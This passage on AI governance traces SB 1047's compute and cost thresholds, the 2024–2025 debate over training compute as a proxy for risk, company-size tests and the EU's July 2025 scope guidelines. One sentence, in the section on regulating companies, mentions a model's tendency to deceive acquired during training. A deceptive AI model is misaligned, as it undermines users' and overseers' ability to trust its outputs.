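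Under Wiener's June amendments, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute that had trained the original. Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. That figure was 30 percent of the compute for an original trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27, so responsibility for derivatives of the larger model would have passed to the company doing the fine-tuning much earlier than under the percentage rule. That company also would not have needed to know how much compute the original developer had used.

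The committee was not satisfied with its own fine-tuning threshold. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training. Yet under the bill, the original developer would remain responsible for the model until someone had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the compute used in a 10^26-operation training run. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

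The committee also had doubts about the main compute figure. Better data and design might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously could be pointless in five years if models a thousand times larger existed by then. The committee therefore gave a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, the power to change both compute figures from 2027. The regulator would have to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and cover the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

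The regulator could not change the $100 million condition. The committee wrote that if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost figure. This restriction on the regulator dates from June, although summaries sometimes group it with the August amendments.

A model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions to be covered, but the regulator controlled only the compute figure. At $2.88 a chip-hour, $100 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator could have covered more models by lowering the compute figure from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. At $0.72, lowering it would have had no effect, because no model trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations costs $100 million. The regulator could still have exempted models by raising the figure to 10^27. Once chip-hours cost less than $1.44, it could only have narrowed the law, because $100 million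 would buy more than 10^26 operations.

The last important changes came on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division after complaints about excessive bureaucracy. Its power over the compute figures went to the existing Government Operations Agency. A supervisory board, enlarged from five members to nine, would still have to approve new regulations.

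Wiener also added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would become a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The agency could change the operations figure but not the floor. Calvin said the floor was meant to protect the open-source ecosystem, and that the amendments followed talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the floor among the August changes but does not attribute it to Anthropic, which had suggested some of them.

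At 2024 prices, the $10 million floor exempted nobody who wasn't already below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning with that many operations takes about 21 million chip-hours at the rate used above, which costs $30 million at $1.44 an hour. The floor would have exempted more developers only if the price of a chip-hour had fallen below about $0.48.

The dollar floor protected small developers however low the agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuning. The committee's own evidence gave a future regulator good reason to lower that threshold a long way. If the agency had lowered it to 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1 million, a start-up that spent $2 million adapting an open model would still have had no duties, because the floor would have kept it from becoming a covered developer.

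Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) at the end of August. This version repeats the $10 million condition in its definition of a "covered model derivative", the kind of copy for which the original developer could remain responsible. Taken literally, this definition means that a copy fine-tuned for $2 million would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting mistake, since Calvin presented the $10 million floor as a protection for the person doing the fine-tuning, not for the original developer. The original developer would still have had to consider later fine-tuning in its safety tests.

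| Version (2024) | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned models | Who could change the compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Derivatives of the original | Legislature |
| May, as the Senate passed it | More than 10^26, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Derivatives of the original | Legislature |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 and more than $100 million | No longer derivatives above 25 percent of the original compute | Legislature |
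| 20 June | The same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| Final text, August | The same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 if the cost exceeds $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

### The dispute over start-ups and open models

Opponents argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and make it risky to publish a model's parameters. The Assembly committee responded in an unusually blunt legislative analysis. It complained of "misconception" about the bill and insisted that the requirements "are not onerous", because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. It added that this amount "cannot be altered except by future legislative action", although the bill would have raised the figure every year with inflation.

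This was a good answer for start-ups training their own models, because a company that could not spend $100 million on the compute for one model would have had no duties as its developer. Falling compute prices would have let it train larger models without acquiring any. Thezvi thought nobody could now honestly claim that the bill applied to academics or small businesses.

The answer was less complete for fine-tuning. Under the committee's own June text, a company could become a developer by spending about $30 million to fine-tune a model that had originally cost more than $100 million. That was still a large sum for a small company, and few fine-tuning projects came near it. But a company could be covered after spending less than $100 million, even once Wiener had added the $10 million floor. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a short guide to the amended bill, gave both amounts.

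Raising the threshold could not fully answer the objection about open models, because that objection concerned large developers. The Chamber of Commerce argued that a company cannot control what others do with a model after publishing it. Yet the bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, and could hold them liable for harm others caused. The Chamber wanted liability to rest with the person who intended the harm. If a large company decided that publishing was too risky, start-ups that relied on its free models would lose them, even though the bill placed no duties on those start-ups.

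Wiener and the committee dealt with much of this by changing developers' duties. From June, the bill would have required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". In August Wiener limited a developer's responsibility to harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

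Another August change addressed a worry about open models. A small company might download a model that others had already fine-tuned with an unknown amount of compute, add a little more training, and cross the threshold without realising it. Calvin said that only a person's own fine-tuning would now count towards the total. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting one large run between them to avoid the rule.

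These changes reduced but did not remove the risk to companies that published their models. A developer still could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. The rule would have had little effect on open models in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was well below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a successor with three times the compute would have passed it and been covered if it also cost more than $100 million.

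### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after Wiener had spent the summer narrowing it to answer industry's complaints. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

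The bill's defenders had already answered the point about smaller models. The Assembly committee had considered it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, one of the most capable models of its day, could cause a critical harm. If that changed, the state could update the threshold. Thezvi's argument about companies behind the frontier also applies here. If a developer first spends much more than $100 million on a larger model, it has to test that model for dangerous capabilities before cheaper models acquire them.

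That is a reasonable defence for general-purpose models, which tend to improve with scale, but the promise of an update was weaker than it sounded. Because of the $100 million condition, only the legislature, not the agency, could have extended the law to a cheap model, however dangerous it turned out to be.

The defence is weakest for the specialised models that Newsom mentioned. A model trained on DNA sequences could help someone design a pathogen even if no larger general-purpose model had shown the same ability. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, but SB 1047 never did. At $1.44 a chip-hour, that much compute would have cost about $100,000, a thousandth of the bill's $100 million threshold. Even the February text would probably have missed such a model, because its alternative to the compute figure relied on benchmarks of general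 performance.

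## The case against training compute, and the turn to company size, 2024 to 2025

Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Researchers had spent that summer arguing over whether training compute is a useful sign of danger at all. New kinds of models soon made the question harder, and by mid-2025 some policy experts wanted legislators to base thresholds on company size instead.

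### The dispute of 2024

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere repeated her case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company trains large models itself, so it had an interest in the outcome.

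She pointed out that neither the US nor the EU had justified its threshold. Choosing one properly would require knowing which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting this. She gave the example of the US executive order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already been trained with six times that much compute, yet it did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

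Heim and Koessler answered her by name the same year. They accepted that compute is linked to risk only through a chain of three imperfect correlations: more compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. But they thought a threshold could still work as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safety measures the developer must take. They also thought cruder measures should carry lighter duties.

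*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case, using a duty to register large models as its example. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to fill in some forms, while the government learns much more about who is building what. The paper argues that until public agencies can evaluate risks well themselves, cost and compute "may be the only tenable proxy available".

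This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It works less well for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because the regulator gets no second chance to examine a model the filter misses. Most of the evidence that accumulated after 2024 concerns these dangerous models.

### Better algorithms and the case of DeepSeek-V3

Hooker collected examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

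These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they measure parameters, not compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Some of the progress of small models therefore came from training them on more text, which a compute threshold counts. Only the gains from cleaner data and better methods undermine the threshold.

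DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a stronger example. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold, a thirtieth of 10^26, and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Yet in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, among the most capable models of March 2025, alongside OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3. The forum discussion *How to update if pre training is dead* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pre-training compute as a later version of R1.

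DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure covers only chip time for that run and leaves out earlier research, experiments and failed attempts, as well as salaries and data, so developing V3 cost more. Even so, a test based on the cost of one run would have caught little, since V3's reported figure was about one-eighteenth of the $100 million in SB 1047's condition.

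Heim and Koessler had anticipated part of this problem. They argued that algorithms improve gradually across the field, not as a way to avoid the law. With any given method, a developer that cuts compute to evade a threshold gets a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* replies that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, on top of the many that start-ups, academics and Chinese companies short of chips already have. This added incentive is probably small compared with the savings on chips, but a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year whatever the developers' motives.

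Lowering the threshold to keep pace would bring in more and more academics and small companies. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year and combined with an index of other risk measures. Heim and Koessler also discuss tying the threshold to the largest model at the time. Either approach would keep the group of covered developers small. But a model as capable as the previous year's leader could escape coverage, even if that leader was dangerous.

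Algorithmic efficiency remains a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can also build a capable model with less compute by starting from one that is already capable. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how distillation could get around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses it to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but needs less compute than the threshold. The law firm doubts that this would succeed in the EU, where the law allows other grounds for classifying a model, but a law that relied only on a compute threshold would not have that fallback.

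Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1 percent of the amount used in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Heim and Koessler found one case in which it took about 14 percent. Together with other improvements made after pre-training, fine-tuning can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such gains.

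The obvious remedy for distillation is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports this, and Recital 111 of the AI Act already counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The remedy works well when one company owns both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into it.

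### Reasoning models and GPT-5

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1. The company had trained o1 to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model generally does better when it has more time to work, and the compute it uses in that time is not training compute.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Google, DeepSeek and nearly every other frontier developer then adopted o1's approach.

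*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more compute per question. The paper also explains that legislators can't simply add this compute to the training total, because the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. It suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as heavy use of compute per question, or it would simply replace the higher one.

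Reasoning models also increased the share of training compute used after pre-training, in the stages known as post-training. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because post-training added so little. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed that share, which observers expected to grow.

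GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest sign that the best model need not be the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's. No earlier GPT model had broken the upward trend in training compute.

Epoch AI explains the drop with rough figures. If OpenAI had spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the new reasoning techniques could match that performance with the same spending on post-training and only $20 million on pre-training. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $70 million for 10^26 operations, the older method would use about 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the newer one about 3.1 × 10^25. A model trained the newer way would be below California's threshold but above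 the EU's.

OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding. Epoch AI therefore regards the drop as temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

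The comparison also depends on counting only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Once experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run cost less.

Defenders of compute thresholds had argued that frontier language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this case when GPT-4 was a current model. Epoch AI's later data did not fit the pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year.

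Scaling was still working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, draws its evidence from eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. The relationship between compute and benchmark scores in that family predicted GPT-4.5's results well or slightly underestimated them. Compute is thus a good guide to capability among models built the same way, but regulators most need a guide when one developer has a new method that another lacks, and compute is a poor one in that case.

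### Disagreement over the count

Even if compute tracked risk perfectly, developers could still arrive at different totals for the same model, and two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether it covers that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list as open questions whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, whether an experimental technique counts if it added nothing, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release.

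*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that developers could exploit some proposed accounting rules. If a developer could leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run, large parts of the work would escape oversight.

A law or regulator can settle most of these questions by choosing a rule, so they are a less serious objection than the examples of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Checking the result is harder. Heim and Koessler expect cloud providers to help, since they can measure a customer's chip use without seeing the model. Estimates by outsiders without such access can differ widely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports estimates of xAI's largest run that range from 10^26 to 10^27.

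### Regulating the company

In a paper published in July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan concluded that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

They argue that compute is a flawed measure, but that nobody has found a better measurable property of models. A law could refer directly to dangerous abilities, but these are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to legal duties.

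They also argue that many risks do not come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might own a highly capable model that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the danger would come from combining them. A company-wide law can address all of these risks, which a law about individual models would tend to miss.

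They think regulating uses is no better. The person using a model can't correct a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training, and rules on use reach far more businesses. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

The remaining premise is that companies change more slowly than their products. American law regulates many financial firms as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, but it regulates medicines individually because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking. They also think legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

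Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI lend some support to their claim that spending changes more slowly than training compute: research compute spending grew by about 80 percent in a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold. But with spending growing at that rate, a $1 billion threshold would also need regular revision.

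Companies could try to evade the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate companies well behind the leaders if dangerous abilities spread to them, although they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

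They also describe a compromise in which the law would cover a whole company if it trained one model above 10^26 operations or spent $100 million on that model's compute. This would keep some weaknesses of compute thresholds but would allow duties to extend to security, staff and internal use.

### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), one of more than 60 responses to the draft, agreed that efficiency gains and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete, but recommended that legislators keep thresholds and update them.

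The final report by Bommasani and colleagues advises legislators to begin with a law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use head count or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse could test models for the relevant abilities, and one concerned with disruption to society could consider how widely people use a model. The report says legislators should then ask how early the chosen quantity can be measured, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The last question matters because companies that judge for themselves whether a law covers them may conclude that it doesn't, which the report says happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

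The group called generic developer-level thresholds, such as company size, "generally undesirable" because a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by head count. A size threshold might also catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

The group also said that legislators should not use training compute alone, and that if they used it at all, it might work best as a first filter. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position. The group found risk tests and observed impact more promising, but there was no agreement yet on which tests to trust, and developers of open models often don't know who uses them. The group wanted legislators to be able to replace whatever measure they chose, as well as change its threshold.

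The group warned about customary measures of size that ignore the AI industry's particular features. This warning applies more directly to revenue than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which measures spending on AI research. That spending is specific to the industry, so a supermarket chain with a small AI team would stay below $1 billion.

### Revenue or research spending

The main objection to a revenue test is that it would miss a dangerous, well-funded laboratory with no sales. For example, a laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $1.2 billion a year on research, and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that it uses only internally, while selling nothing. A $500 million revenue test would not cover that laboratory, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would.

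The table compares this laboratory with three other hypothetical companies. The efficient developer has trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, earns $50 million in revenue and spends $200 million on research. The supermarket chain has $60 billion in revenue and spends $30 million on AI. The established developer exceeds all three figures.

| Company | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $1 billion in AI research spending |
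|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supermarket chain | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Established developer | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Companies already record revenue in their accounts, and it gives some indication of whether they can afford to comply. Most frontier developers also eventually need sales to pay for their chips, so a developer without revenue may not stay that way for long. But under a test based on last year's revenue, a company that launched its first product in January and earned $2 billion by December would not be covered until the new year. The spending test avoids much of this delay because it also counts planned spending.

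Research spending is harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers work that aims at reasoning comparable to or beyond typical human cognition, and a company could dispute which of its projects have that aim. Accounting choices also affect the total. Epoch AI counted OpenAI's research compute spending for 2024 as $5 billion by assuming the company spread part of the cost over two years. With four years, the same method would have given $7 billion. Both amounts are well above $1 billion, but a similar difference could decide whether a smaller company is covered.

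Neither a revenue test nor a spending test would cover an efficient developer. With $1 billion, a company could pay for more than 170 final training runs like DeepSeek-V3's, at $5.6 million each, although experiments and salaries would use up much of the money first. A spending test is better for reaching a wealthy laboratory without sales, while a revenue test is mainly suited to sparing companies that might struggle with the cost of compliance.

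A test that requires both high compute and high revenue excludes a supermarket chain that trains no frontier models, but it also excludes a laboratory that trains them and has no sales. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses this joint test for its stricter tier, so such a laboratory would have to report on its new models but would not have to publish a safety framework.

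## The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025

In mid-2025, the European Commission gave training compute a larger role in applying the AI Act, while California's advisers were warning against relying on it alone. The Act itself set only one compute threshold, in Article 51, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. It set no threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, or when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied both thresholds on 18 July, two weeks before the duties took effect.

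The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should fit this description, but it doesn't specify how much data counts as large. A start-up with a small language model could not tell from these provisions whether it had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act is even vaguer about modified models. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the recital doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes.

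The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published its first answers for comment on 22 April 2025 in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The Commission changed almost every number in them before it published the guidelines in July.

| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
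| What the model must generate | Text or images | Text or speech, or images or video from text |
| When a modifier takes on basic duties | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's compute |
| When a modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, or if it does not, when the combined total passes 10^25 | Above a third of the original's compute, if the original poses systemic risk |
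| Accepted inaccuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5 percent | An overall error of up to 30 percent |

It is unclear who persuaded the Commission to make these changes. The Commission took comments until 22 May, showed a version to member states on 30 June, and drew on a pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre, but it attributes no change to any of these sources.

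In Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the firm's technology lawyer Wouter Seinen objected to measuring compute at all. He saw no clear link between compute and a model's importance or risk, and questioned how the Commission would audit developers' figures. He also thought the approach broke with the EU's tradition of technology-neutral law. The Commission agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy but kept it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and data in one number. The Commission may use benchmarks later.

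### From 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office based its draft figure on four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For the final text, the Commission removed the two models with the least compute and added six others. It explained in a footnote that non-commercial groups, such as academics, had trained the two removed models purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. Seven of the resulting eight models used about 10^23 FLOP or more.

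Three of the draft's four models were above 10^22 FLOP. Two of those three fall below the new threshold of 10^23, and the third, an image generator, is almost exactly at it. One of the two is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission kept it on the final list of reference models even though it falls below the threshold.

At $1.44 per chip-hour and the chip speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000 and 10^23 about $100,000. The change therefore helped developers who could spend tens of thousands of dollars on a training run but not hundreds of thousands, probably including many universities and small companies. It made no difference to the large developers, whose models had been above 10^23 since GPT-3.

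The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. That figure is generous to developers. By the usual formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach it, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Five of the eight reference models have at least 1.5 billion parameters, which raises the typical figure. A threshold closer to the literal wording of Recital 98 would have been somewhat lower.

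The Commission calls the figure only an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it shows the required range of abilities, and a model trained with more does not count if it lacks them.

### Large models that are not general-purpose

The Commission based its criterion for general-purpose models on what a model produces as well as on compute, because compute alone would have included any large weather simulator. It singled out language because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce a wide range of material.

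The final condition is broader than the draft's in some ways and narrower in others. A model that generates only speech now meets it. Such a model would not have met the draft criterion, although its developer might still have had duties if benchmarks showed it to be as versatile as a text model. An image generator that does not work from text would have met the draft criterion but should not meet the final one.

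A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives examples of such models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, it generates speech |
| Composes music with lyrics | Yes, it generates speech |
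| Makes sound effects, with some incoherent speech | Yes, it generates speech |
| Sharpens images or fills in missing parts | Yes, it generates images |
| Plays chess or video games | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No |

The example about sharpening images doesn't fit the final criterion, since such a model starts from a picture, not text. The same example appears in the draft, where any image output was enough, so the Commission probably forgot to adjust the reasoning, though the result is the same either way.

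The AI Office's draft had suggested that a model trained only on code could fall outside the presumption because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped this example and specified that "text" includes code. A developer can still argue that its coding model is too narrow, but it can no longer cite the draft in support.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission did not want every company that adapts a model to have a provider's duties. It borrowed a principle from EU product law, under which a product can count as new after an important change to its performance, purpose or type. A company that adapts an AI model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission uses compute to judge.

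The AI Office had proposed fixed thresholds, each a third of the figure for a newly trained model. Anyone modifying an existing model would have taken on basic duties above roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP and systemic-risk duties above roughly 3 × 10^24. The Commission instead made the threshold a third of the compute used to train the original model. California's legislators had made the opposite change a year earlier, when they replaced a 25 percent rule in SB 1047 with a fixed figure.

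Suppose a company modifies Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The company has duties as the provider of the modified model only above that amount. It then has both basic and systemic-risk duties, because a modified version of a systemic-risk model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

| Compute used to modify Llama 3.1 405B | Duties under the draft | Duties under the final text |
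|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Basic | None |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk | None |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk | None |
| 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk | Basic and systemic-risk |

At $1.44 per chip-hour, the company could spend more than $12 million on computing before it became a provider. Under the draft, spending about $3,300 would have triggered the basic duties.

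The Commission preferred a relative threshold because each token of extra training takes more compute on a larger model. Under the draft, a company would have reached the basic threshold after training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 1.4 billion tokens, or an 8-billion-parameter model on about 69 billion. Under the one-third rule, the company can use about a third as many tokens as the original developer did before reaching the threshold, whatever the model's size.

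Tying the threshold to the original model's training compute is fairer between modifiers, but it means that the larger the original model, the more training a modifier can do without taking on duties. A company that trains a new model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks. A company that uses the same amount of compute to modify Llama 3.1 does not, although its work could change the model a great deal.

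Few companies benefit from this yet. The AI Office assumed in April 2025 that few or no modifications passed even its lower systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission called the final rule "primarily forward-looking".

### When the original figure is unknown

A relative threshold requires the modifier to know how much compute the original developer used, and many developers do not publish this. The Commission therefore kept the draft's approach as a fallback. If the modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

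The fallback is usually much stricter than the main rule. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1's training compute secret, a modifier would have become a provider after using about a quarter as much compute as the main rule allows. The difference is larger for models just below the stricter tier. If the original model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier who doesn't know it can use only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth as much. Original developers can therefore create duties for their customers by withholding the figure, so customers have good reason to ask for it.

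### A gap just below 10^25

The AI Office had included a second way for modifiers to fall into the stricter tier. A modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP, the modification pushed the combined total above that threshold, and the modifier knew or should have known the original model's compute. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the finished model's risks, since the original developer had no duty to.

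The Commission left this route out of the final section on modifiers without giving a reason. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold. But the company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not meet the criterion for becoming a provider. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still decide that such a modification had changed the model significantly, because the one-third rule is only indicative, but the modifier would have had little warning.

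A company can also become a provider without doing any training, under a rule that does not depend on compute. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### What counts as training compute

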